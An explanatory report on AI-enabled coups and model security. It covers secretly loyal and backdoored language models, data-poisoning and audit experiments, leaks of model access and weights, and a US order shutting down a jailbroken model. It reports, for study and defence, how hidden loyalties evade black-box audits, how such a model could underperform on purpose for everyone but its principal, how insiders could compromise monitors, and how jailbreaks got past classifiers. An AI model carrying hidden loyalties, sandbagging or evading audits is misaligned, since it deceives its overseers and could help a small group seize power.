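In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* that control of this kind could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a country. They note that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders and civil servants to carry out policy, and both sometimes refuse. AI systems that could do these jobs would remove that check. The report is about AI that outperforms the best human experts at things like weapons development, political strategy and hacking, which was well beyond what existed at the time. It describes three risk factors.

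An AI system can be openly loyal to an institution's leaders. A head of state might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots obey his orders, and the designers might never settle whether those orders or the law should come first. This can happen without any deception. In a crisis, a government might deploy such systems quickly and leave the question for later.

The second factor is secret loyalties, and Davidson and his co-authors worry most about executives at a leading AI company. They conceded that in 2025 it would have been very hard to plant a secret loyalty in a prominent model without colleagues noticing, because the work would have needed so many people. That protection weakens once AI does the research and the work needs fewer people. An executive could tell the AI systems doing the research to make the next model secretly loyal, and that model could do the same to its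 successor, and so on until an army bought one of these models.

The third factor, exclusive access, means only a few people can use the most capable model, or use it without its usual limits. This can be dangerous even if no government or army has deployed AI widely, because those few people could use the model to plan a political campaign, design weapons or break into other systems. Exclusive access also makes the second factor worse, because someone with much better AI than everyone else could plant a loyalty that nobody else's tools could detect. The secretly loyal model could then perform badly on purpose for everyone except its principal.

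In *46* (Filan, 2025), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Davidson thought a coup could succeed if 10% of military AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Davidson drew on the political scientist Naunihal Singh's explanation of military coups. According to Singh, soldiers want to end up on the winning side, so a small force can succeed if it convinces the others that it has already won.

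The argument is conditional. It is illustrated with invented scenarios and comes without an overall probability. The first two factors matter mainly if governments and armies hand over to AI work that people now do. Davidson and his co-authors expect military competition to push them into it. A sceptic could answer that armies test new equipment for years and that a partly automated army still has plenty of soldiers who can refuse. Exclusive access is closest to present conditions, since OpenAI and Anthropic already keep models stronger than the ones they sell. However, a lead of some months over the public falls far short of the power to overthrow a government. The experiments mostly concern secret loyalties, and test whether someone could plant one and whether anyone else would notice.

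### Whether safety training removes a planted behaviour

Developers first pretrain a new model on an enormous amount of text, then teach it in later stages to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This later training might be expected to remove any bad behaviour the model picked up earlier.

In the January 2024 study *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere planted back doors in language models and then gave the models safety training. The back doors could survive the training, according to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026). Adversarial training, in which researchers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it not to, could hide a back door instead of removing it. This makes sense if the researchers never find the trigger, since the model then learns to behave well only in the cases they tried.

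Hubinger and colleagues also found that back doors were more likely to survive in larger models. But the researchers inserted the back doors deliberately, after pretraining, so the study provides little evidence about how easily an attacker could insert one. Monte MacDiarmid, who co-wrote the study, and colleagues later detected models of this type with fairly simple measurements of their internal activity. Lamerton and Roger consider it unsettled whether those measurements would also work on a model trained to avoid detection.

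### How many documents an attacker needs

An outsider's best chance of planting a back door is to poison the training data by slipping in documents that teach the model the hidden behaviour. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to try to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input.

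A hundred poisoned documents did not create a back door, but 250 did in models of every size tested, even though the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If the number needed had grown in proportion to the training text, the 13-billion-parameter model would have needed about 5,400. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training text. One person could write 250 documents, so someone with no access to a developer's systems might still be able to change its model.

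The team chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining, but a back door that produces gibberish would let an attacker disrupt a model and hardly direct it. They did not test whether the back door would survive realistic safety training. In a separate test, a phrase made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

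The team also tested poisoning in the later stage of training. It trained existing models from Meta and OpenAI to comply with harmful requests when given a certain phrase. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. This behaviour is more useful to an attacker, but the data for this stage is usually private, so the attacker would probably need help from an insider or a contractor.

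Later work has mostly made poisoning look more practical. For example, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes back doors, planted during pretraining, that survived every later training stage in two small models.

### Searching a model for a planted objective

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues published an experiment on detecting hidden objectives. One group trained a model to exploit flaws in the way its training rewarded it, and four other teams investigated the model without knowing that objective. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Lamerton and Roger add that tools for examining the model's internal activity could recover the objective, but asking the model about it directly never worked under realistic conditions.

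Four teams and one model are a small sample, and the same people cannot repeat such a game once they know the answer. So Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models and had an AI system investigate them. Each was a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version quietly favoured Russia's interests in discussions of policy, and another gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treated everyone else normally. The researchers also trained the models not to confess.

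The investigator, Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using only ordinary conversation. The best tool, in which a second AI model wrote many varied openings for the suspect model to continue, raised that to 58%. Tools for examining the model's internals helped in some cases but did worse overall than the best ways of questioning it.

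The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and hidden the behaviour. Averaged across the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest type of model and 22.2% with the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore warn against trusting an audit method that has worked on only one type. A more capable investigator might do better, but the test models may be easier to audit than a real case, because a brief, narrow round of extra training tends to leave recognisable traces.

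Lamerton and Roger focused on secret loyalty. They trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model with public weights, to encourage users with extreme views to commit harmful acts that would benefit a particular politician. The models gave this encouragement in about 70% of test conversations that met these conditions. They did so in at most 2.5% of conversations when the user lacked such views or a different politician would have benefited.

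The auditors could only talk to the models or supply text for them to continue, which researchers call black-box access. Lamerton and Roger varied how much the auditors knew. Auditors who knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty never found it with any of five standard techniques. Those who also knew what kind of conversation triggered it did no better. When auditors knew the politician's name, the most successful technique worked in 10% to 17% of attempts, depending on the model's size.

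Checking the training data worked much better. An AI monitor that rated random samples of the conversations picked out poisoned ones even when they made up about 3% of the data, but it raised more false alarms as the share fell.

### What carries over to a frontier developer

The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained had 13 billion parameters, and the largest in the audit experiments had 70 billion. Frontier models are probably much larger, although their developers rarely publish the figures. Nothing in these studies suggests that size protects a model. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed the same as models grew, and the back doors in *Sleeper Agents* lasted better in larger models. Applying these results to frontier models still assumes that the pattern continues at larger sizes.

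The planted behaviours were also simple, which is a stronger reason for caution. As a comparison, Lamerton and Roger trained a plain back door with one trigger and one response, which took fewer than 1,000 examples. Their secret loyalty took much longer to install, using data from a collection of about 60,000 conversations. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* suggests that a goal-directed loyalty may need substantially more data than a simple link between a trigger and a response. The figure of 250 documents is therefore a poor guide to how much data it would take to make a model serve a foreign government.

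The coup argument also requires a model that can judge when to act and when to stay quiet. Banerjee and Aarne thought the models available when they wrote lacked the awareness and independence for this but might acquire them soon. AI has improved quickly enough that such an assessment can go out of date within months.

A developer is better placed than outside auditors to find a hidden loyalty, at least in principle. Its staff can inspect the weights, the training data and saved versions of the model from every stage, while the auditors who failed to find the loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's experiment could only feed the models text. But the monitor that succeeded was looking for conversations that openly encouraged violence, in a collection where at least one in 32 was poisoned. In the training data of the largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned, the rate was roughly one in 600,000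 passages of the same length. A developer could have an AI system read all the data, but this would be expensive, and Banerjee and Aarne describe poisoned data that such a system failed to recognise even when given an exact description of the attack.

A developer also loses its advantage if the person who planted the behaviour runs the checks. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* points out that someone with access to the training process could compromise the monitoring system as well as the model.

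### Whether anyone has found one in a deployed model

No developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed a back door in a deployed frontier model. News reports on the subject still tend to describe demonstrations, as in Pogorelec (2026), *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*.

The closest thing to a real case involves DeepSeek R1, a leading Chinese model released in January 2025. Banerjee and Aarne state as fact that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, that DeepSeek trained on it, and that users could then get past the model's safeguards. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote, and they cite no confirmation from DeepSeek. Users often get past a model's safeguards without touching its training data, so a bypass of R1's safeguards would not prove that the planted text was the cause.

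*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions. Under the usual definition, someone must create a secret loyalty on purpose, so the searches don't qualify if xAI was right that nobody intended them. Anthropic has denied having a back door into the military systems that use Claude.

The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that none exists. The audit methods miss many behaviours that researchers know are there, and a company that found a back door in its own product would have commercial reasons to keep quiet about it.

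### Fewer leaks or less concentrated power

RAND's suggested caps would reduce the number of people with access to the weights, and so the number who could steal a model or plant something in it. But according to the coup argument, a small group is itself a danger, since its members may have capabilities that nobody else can match or even knows about.

The two aims conflict less than they seem to, because exclusive access mainly concerns who can use a model, and RAND's caps leave ordinary use open to the public. The difficulty is with capabilities that are dangerous to use, because each new user could do harm without access to the weights. Forethought's recommendations therefore depend on the capability.

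| Capability | Who should have it, according to Forethought |
|---|---|
| Weapons development | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing the work |
| Hacking and cyber defence | First those who protect critical systems, under monitoring by several parties; others later |
| AI research | The developer's employees and outside auditors |
| Strategy and planning | Usually the public; otherwise at least staff, board members, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |

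An example with invented numbers shows why it matters that more than one person has access. Suppose each person with access has a 1% chance of leaking a dangerous capability in a year, and a 10% chance of going along quietly if a colleague abuses it. If one other person is watching, the chance that nobody objects is 10%. If five are watching and decide independently, that chance falls to 0.001%, while the chance that at least one of the five leaks the capability in a year is only about 5%. With fifty people, the chance of a leak would be nearly 40%. A handful of people therefore provides most of the protection against abuse with a modest increase in the risk of a leak.

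The assumption of independence is the weak part, because a chief executive who wants to abuse a model will choose five people who owe him their jobs. Adding one person he cannot dismiss would help more than adding more of his subordinates.

In mid-2026, safety researchers were concerned about the gap between insiders' and outsiders' access to AI models. *Model access for third-parties*, a post, guessed that public models would probably lag three to six months behind the best internal ones. The same delay matters more as progress speeds up. The post cites a forecast by the AI Futures Project, a research group, in which the best internal model at one point speeds up software research 84-fold, while the model from three months earlier speeds it up only 9-fold. These projections depend heavily on how fast AI comes to improve itself. One commenter expected access to narrow inside the leading company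 too, possibly to a secret group of employees.

### Outside audits

Forethought recommends that independent auditors check models for secret loyalties, with access to the weights, the training data, the code and its change history. The experiments support giving auditors this much access, because questioning a model often failed to detect the problem. But it would also increase the number of people who could leak the model. If a company refuses to give outsiders this access, Forethought suggests that internal teams do the deep audit while outsiders do a more limited one. That would offer little protection against an executive who oversees the internal team.

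Auditors may also have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, and at present they depend on its goodwill. According to comments under *Model access for third-parties*, OpenAI let the evaluation group METR test GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards. Another evaluator, Apollo Research, did not have access to Anthropic's Fable with its restrictions on AI research removed. Some commenters thought evaluators had good reason to keep special access quiet, since publicity could attract hackers and bring the companies many similar requests. Others replied that evaluators who stay silent cannot tell the public when a company has refused them something important.

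*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, gives a more hopeful view of audits because the list of plausible principals is short. It counts about 25 high-priority ones, mainly senior officials and AI executives, and between 500 and 2,000 if technical insiders are included. Auditors could test a model for loyalty to each of them by name. Lamerton and Roger's results partly support this plan. A success rate of 10% to 17% per attempt is low, but an auditor who asked the right questions dozens of times would probably see some sign of the loyalty. However, when Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations with much more ordinary data, the rate fell to between zero and 3%, even for auditors who knew the name.

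### Several independent holders

Governments could also buy AI from several developers and have the models check one another's work. The same LessWrong post argues that this should catch a secret loyalty, since someone who had compromised Claude would probably not have compromised Gemini and GPT too. For military systems, Forethought adds that manufacturers must not all use the same developer's AI to design them, or one secret loyalty could end up in every weapon.

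This defence fails if one actor infiltrates every major developer, or if one developer gets so far ahead that no other developer's model can check its work. The post predicts that several states will have covert insiders at frontier companies by the time AI can automate research, and that one company will more likely than not pull ahead. If those forecasts are right, cross-checking may stop working around the time it matters most.

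When more organisations hold a model, there are also more places to steal it from, as with Claude's three cloud hosts. Supporters of a single national AI project can fairly argue that it would be easier to guard and would reduce the pressure to cut corners in a race. Forethought accepts these advantages but recommends against centralising unless other risks make it necessary, because a single project would have no rival able to audit it and little reason to share its best models.

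### Logged use

If a company logged every use of a powerful model, it could give more people access and still catch some of those who abuse it. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that the most important part of these logs is what people write to the model. Someone who wants an automated researcher to plant a secret loyalty must ask for it in fairly plain language, and a reviewer can understand that request even if the AI's own work has become too complex to follow.

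This assumes that the attacker asks an AI to do the job. An engineer who prepared the poisoned data by hand would leave no such request, although according to the post, the work will be too difficult for most individuals without AI's help. Reviewers may also fail to recognise misuse, because searching for a software flaw is the first step both in repairing it and in exploiting it. Forethought also notes that some patterns of abuse would show up only over many sessions.

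Senior people are again the hardest to guard against. A chief executive could demand a version of the model that keeps no record, arguing that monitoring slows him down or creates legal risk. A rule against this is not enough if people can bypass it, as someone at xAI bypassed code review in May 2025. Forethought wants the protections to hold against even the most senior insiders, and suggests that access to models without safeguards require several people's permission.

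It also suggests taking a digital fingerprint of the weights immediately after training and storing it in several places, so that any later change to the model could be detected. The fingerprint cannot reveal a loyalty instilled during training. To find one, investigators would need the training records, preferably in a copy that the company's leaders could not edit. Whoever kept that copy could read some of the most valuable research in the industry.

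## The leak of access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a limited group of users, much as Forethought had recommended for hacking capabilities. A small online group was reportedly using the model without permission on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it.

### Project Glasswing

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, but Anthropic restricted it because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that such models could "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at this work. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic wanted the people who repair such software to have the model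 before attackers had anything similar.

Anthropic gave organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. It named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June it added about 150 more, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The new organisations were in 15 countries and brought the total to about 200, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

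The number of people with access was much larger. David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, thought that thousands probably had access even in April, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). His guess is plausible, since 50 organisations with 40 users each would make 2,000 people. The scheme let them send tasks to the model through Anthropic's service or a cloud company's, but did not give them the weights.

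### Two weeks of unauthorised use

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) made the leak public on 21 April. An unnamed source said that a handful of people in a private online forum had used the model regularly since the day it was announced. Bloomberg also saw screenshots and a live demonstration, which leave little doubt that the group had access. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group gained access through that contractor. Tech Brew's *Random Discord group got Anthropic Mythos before CISA* (2026) notes that the group had the model before CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

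The forum is for gathering information about unreleased AI models, and its members described their motive as curiosity, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). They reportedly avoided cybersecurity tasks so that Anthropic would not notice them. This account comes from the group's own side, and only Anthropic could confirm it, from its logs. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models, but nobody seems to have confirmed this.

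Anthropic said it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview" through a supplier's environment. It had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond that environment or affected its own systems. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) describes the investigation as still under way. Anthropic does not appear to have published its final findings, so the public doesn't know how many people used the model, what they asked it or exactly when Anthropic cut them off.

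Lindner thought a leak was bound to happen because every organisation Anthropic added made one more likely. This is reasonable in general but doesn't quite fit this leak, which reportedly came from a contractor that had access because it evaluated models. No report describes the contractor as one of the chosen partners, so Anthropic's published list left out at least one organisation whose staff could access Mythos Preview.

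Lindner also concluded that China must already have gained access. A state agency could certainly have exploited a weakness that hobbyists exploited, but the case doesn't show that anyone else did.

### What a developer can do after each kind of leak

The forum's members never had a copy of Mythos Preview, so Anthropic could record any request they made, refuse it, or answer it with a different model. It could have done none of this if they had taken the weights.

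| Can the developer still... | After a leak of use | After a leak of weights |
|---|---|---|
| See what people do with the model? | Yes, in its logs | No |
| Change the model they are using? | Yes | No, but they can change it themselves |
| Stop them from using it? | Yes, by closing accounts or taking the model offline | No |
| Take back what they have already learned from it? | No | No |

In June, Anthropic disabled the later Mythos 5 for every customer after a US government order, showing how completely it could stop its own service (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

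Closing an account does not undo what the user has already done. If a member of the forum had found an unknown flaw in a web browser on the third day, they would still know about it after losing access. But Anthropic could have found the conversation in its logs and warned the browser's maker. If someone stole a model's weights, the developer would have no such record and could only guess which flaws the thief had found.

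Logs help only if someone notices that a user should not have access. If the group's requests arrived under a contractor's permissions, they may have looked like the contractor's ordinary work. That could explain why two weeks apparently went by before Anthropic acted. Avoiding cybersecurity tasks would also have helped the group go unnoticed, because Anthropic had the most reason to watch for those tasks.

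### The Llama leak of 2023

In 2023, Meta lost control of the weights of Llama, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. It announced the models on 24 February and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan.

Meta asked websites to remove copies, but anyone who had downloaded the files could share them again. In March the programmer Georgi Gerganov released software that could run the smallest version on an ordinary laptop. Other people trained the models further to follow instructions. Meta could not see who was running these copies or switch them off, and corrections to its own version would not have changed them.

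Two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in June to ask how the company had assessed the risks. In July Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. The leak therefore harmed Meta much less than it would harm a company that makes its money by selling access.

Meta had sent complete copies of a model to people outside the company, any of whom could pass one on. Anthropic let its partners and contractors use Mythos Preview without giving them copies, so a careless or dishonest one could leak only access. This probably protected the weights better than choosing partners carefully could have.

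A frontier model would also be harder for a thief to run than the smallest Llama. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that running a model published in 2024 took about $200,000 in chips, and Mythos Preview may well need more. Most hobbyists would be unable to afford that, but a well-funded criminal group, a company or a state could.

### Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026 a different group of outsiders got into Anthropic's office systems, but not its models. Cathedral, a security start-up, told Anthropic that its AI agents had taken less than 12 hours to find ways to reach sensitive internal information. The agents used flaws in business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. According to Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers’ New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, Anthropic said the researchers had first spent several days trying and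 failing to break into Anthropic's own software.

Cathedral's draft report, which The Washington Post reviewed, listed meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. Some of those messages discussed advanced AI models, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including business contacts and basic records of user accounts. It said they had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

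The two companies disagreed about how much this mattered. Cathedral called it a "wake-up call for every company in America", because flaws in everyday software had exposed one of the most advanced organisations. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the consequences for national security. Anthropic pays outside researchers to report security flaws, and it accused Cathedral of breaking the rules of this bug bounty programme by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral said it had looked at as little data as possible, in line with good practice.

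Cathedral and Anthropic both had reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells protection against attacks like this one, and one of its founders, Gavin Kliger, reportedly took part in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and its prospectus is dated the same day as the Post's article. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, read the draft at the Post's request. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He said that every company struggles with outside software connected to its systems, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

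Stamos's view fits the facts that both companies accept. Cathedral showed that an outsider could read some of Anthropic's internal records, which is much less than being able to use, change or copy a model. The Slack messages could still matter because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues noted, a few sentences can be enough to reveal a training technique. Neither company has published what the messages contained.

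Anthropic also responded faster than it seems to have in April. According to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), the company said that its monitoring had detected some of Cathedral's activity before the start-up reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. It found no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws. An intruder moving through office systems is probably easier to detect than someone using a contractor's account to ask a model questions.

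### How quickly a stolen model falls behind

A stolen model loses its value partly because some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download. Once an open-weight model matches the stolen one, the thief has little that other people cannot get for free. The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones is therefore a rough measure of how long a thief would have an advantage.

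*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag as the number of days since closed models first reached the current scores of open ones. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind on general benchmarks, and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

Open-weight models seem to lag further behind closed ones in cybersecurity, the skill that made Mythos Preview dangerous. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry gives the October estimate from Epoch AI, a research group. The best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about the same as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier.

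CAISI (2026), a US government centre that evaluates AI models, found a shorter lag in cybersecurity than in general abilities, the opposite of what Raschka's and Epoch AI's figures suggest. It tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, after its release in June. It found that the model's general abilities were similar to those of a closed model from December 2025, a lag of about six months, and that its cyber abilities were similar to those of one from February 2026, a lag of about four months.

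The choice of test explains some of the disagreement. According to the Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding and confirming software flaws, while Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On a test of turning flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. So an open model may be as useful to defenders as a stolen one well before it is as useful to attackers.

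The most direct evidence about the Mythos models comes from a December test by the UK AI Security Institute. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on simulated computer networks. They did about equally well on three new networks, and neither completed the hardest. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights about five months later, in November.

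Mythos 5 was better than Mythos Preview, so someone who had stolen the Preview's weights on 7 April would probably have lost most of their advantage by November. The forum's two weeks of access came at the start of that period, when almost nobody outside the approved organisations had a model as good.

Stealing a model before its release would give the thief a longer lead over open-weight models. Public models may trail the best internal ones by three to six months, according to a guess mentioned earlier, and open-weight models trail public ones by another six or seven months in cybersecurity. A thief who took a new internal model as soon as it was finished could stay ahead of open-weight models for 9 to 13 months. The lead would last longer if the companies behind the best open-weight models stopped publishing them.

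Defenders can also use the months before open models catch up to repair flaws that attackers could otherwise exploit. By June, Anthropic's partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. Once open models catch up, stolen copies give less of an advantage, though they can still do harm. Everyone then has access to a model of that strength, and no developer can recall it.

### Whether anyone has stolen a leading model's weights

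No developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights. Linwei Ding took files about Google's computing infrastructure. OpenAI said it had no sign that Alfozan took weights, and Cathedral did not reach Anthropic's weights.

The closest confirmed case involves the French developer Mistral. In January 2024 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an older Mistral model. As with Llama, Mistral had given the weights to somebody outside the company.

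No theft of the weights has been confirmed, but that is only moderately reassuring. A skilled thief would copy the weights without leaving obvious traces and would have good reason to keep the copy private, whereas the forum's members showed their access to a journalist. A developer that discovered a theft might prefer not to announce it. California's SB 53 does not always require the developer to tell the state, because it counts stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury.

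## The US order that switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic switched off its two newest models for every customer, less than five hours after receiving a letter from the US Commerce Department. The government used export law, which it had previously applied to AI mainly by restricting chip sales. Nothing published suggests that it held a copy of either model or could log in to the machines running them.

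Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Anyone could use Fable 5, but smaller AI systems called classifiers monitored each conversation and blocked requests that looked like hacking. A jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards, might therefore give the public some of the abilities Anthropic had reserved for its partners.

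### From a phone call to a shutdown

Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak of Fable 5 within days and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about another matter, as Herrera and Nolan reported in *The week that changed AI* (2026). The officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. At least five other companies contacted senior officials by Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

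Accounts of what happened on Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that officials called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* also reports a dispute over whether officials had been able to reach Dario Amodei. These sources are all anonymous and have a side to defend, but they agree that officials asked before issuing the order and that Anthropic argued with them.

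Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In the letter, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Amodei that the company needed a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by News Times, quotes this wording. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed.

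In a blog post, Willison (2026) published the log of a program that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The program got its last reply just before 9:58 p.m. and an error message at 9:59, which was 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived.

The jailbreak was probably not the only reason for the order. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had first threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with access to Mythos had ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Other reports identify the organisation as a South Korean telecommunications company. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecoms firm when the government asked. The National Security Agency was also pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's finding seems to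 have given officials an opportunity to impose controls that some of them already wanted.

### Why Anthropic disabled the models for Americans too

Lutnick's order did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic withdrew them from everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, and each request it answered for an unlicensed foreigner might have been an offence. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that people sign up for such services with little more than an email address and can easily disguise their location. An American could also pass the models' answers to anyone.

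Checking individual accounts would not have been enough either, because many companies build Claude into their own products or internal tools, and Anthropic may know only which company sent a request. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised these companies to find out which of their foreign staff could reach the two models indirectly. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available to everyone.

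The order also covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff. American employees could lawfully keep working with both models, but their foreign colleagues might need a licence from the Commerce Department.

### The deemed-export rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, even in conversation, as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export. For example, if a Texas company shows a controlled chip design to a Brazilian engineer who works there on a visa, the law treats the company as having exported the design to Brazil.

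The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* explains that the rule exempts US citizens and permanent residents, so the order would have covered a French researcher at Anthropic on a work visa, but not after they received a green card. Some of the many non-citizens Thiergart noted among the industry's technical staff are presumably permanent residents and therefore exempt. Anthropic has not published how many employees the order affected.

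The Commerce Department imposed the requirement through an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence from now on. The department has often sent such letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter to Anthropic applied to almost everyone who is not American.

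### The argument over the legal basis

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers Lutnick cited. The first, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. A Reuters report in Dawn confirms that Lutnick named this risk, but he gave Anthropic no details of it. It is also hard to see how a rule about a few hostile countries could justify a ban on Canadians.

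Most of the legal criticism concerns whether using a model is an export at all. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes three things the government might have wanted to control.

- **The weights** fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive them, so a control on the weights would affect only foreign employees who work with them.
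- **Dangerous answers**, such as working attack code, might count as technology, because the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use other controlled items.
- **Access to the running model** is the most doubtful, because the government has not traditionally treated foreigners' use of American online software as an export.

The department's past positions support that doubt. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. All three were still on the department's website in June. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

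Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers whether the government could reply that access might amount to a slow release of the technology. A foreign laboratory can send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process known as distillation. The essay finds this reply unconvincing because the regulations allow companies to give foreigners in the United States the finished, machine-readable version of a program, even though an expert could laboriously work out the source code from it.

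A lawyer writing in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* thinks the government acted cautiously and lawfully in stopping a possible export before settling the technical question. Rozenshtein himself called the government's legal authority plausible, but Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

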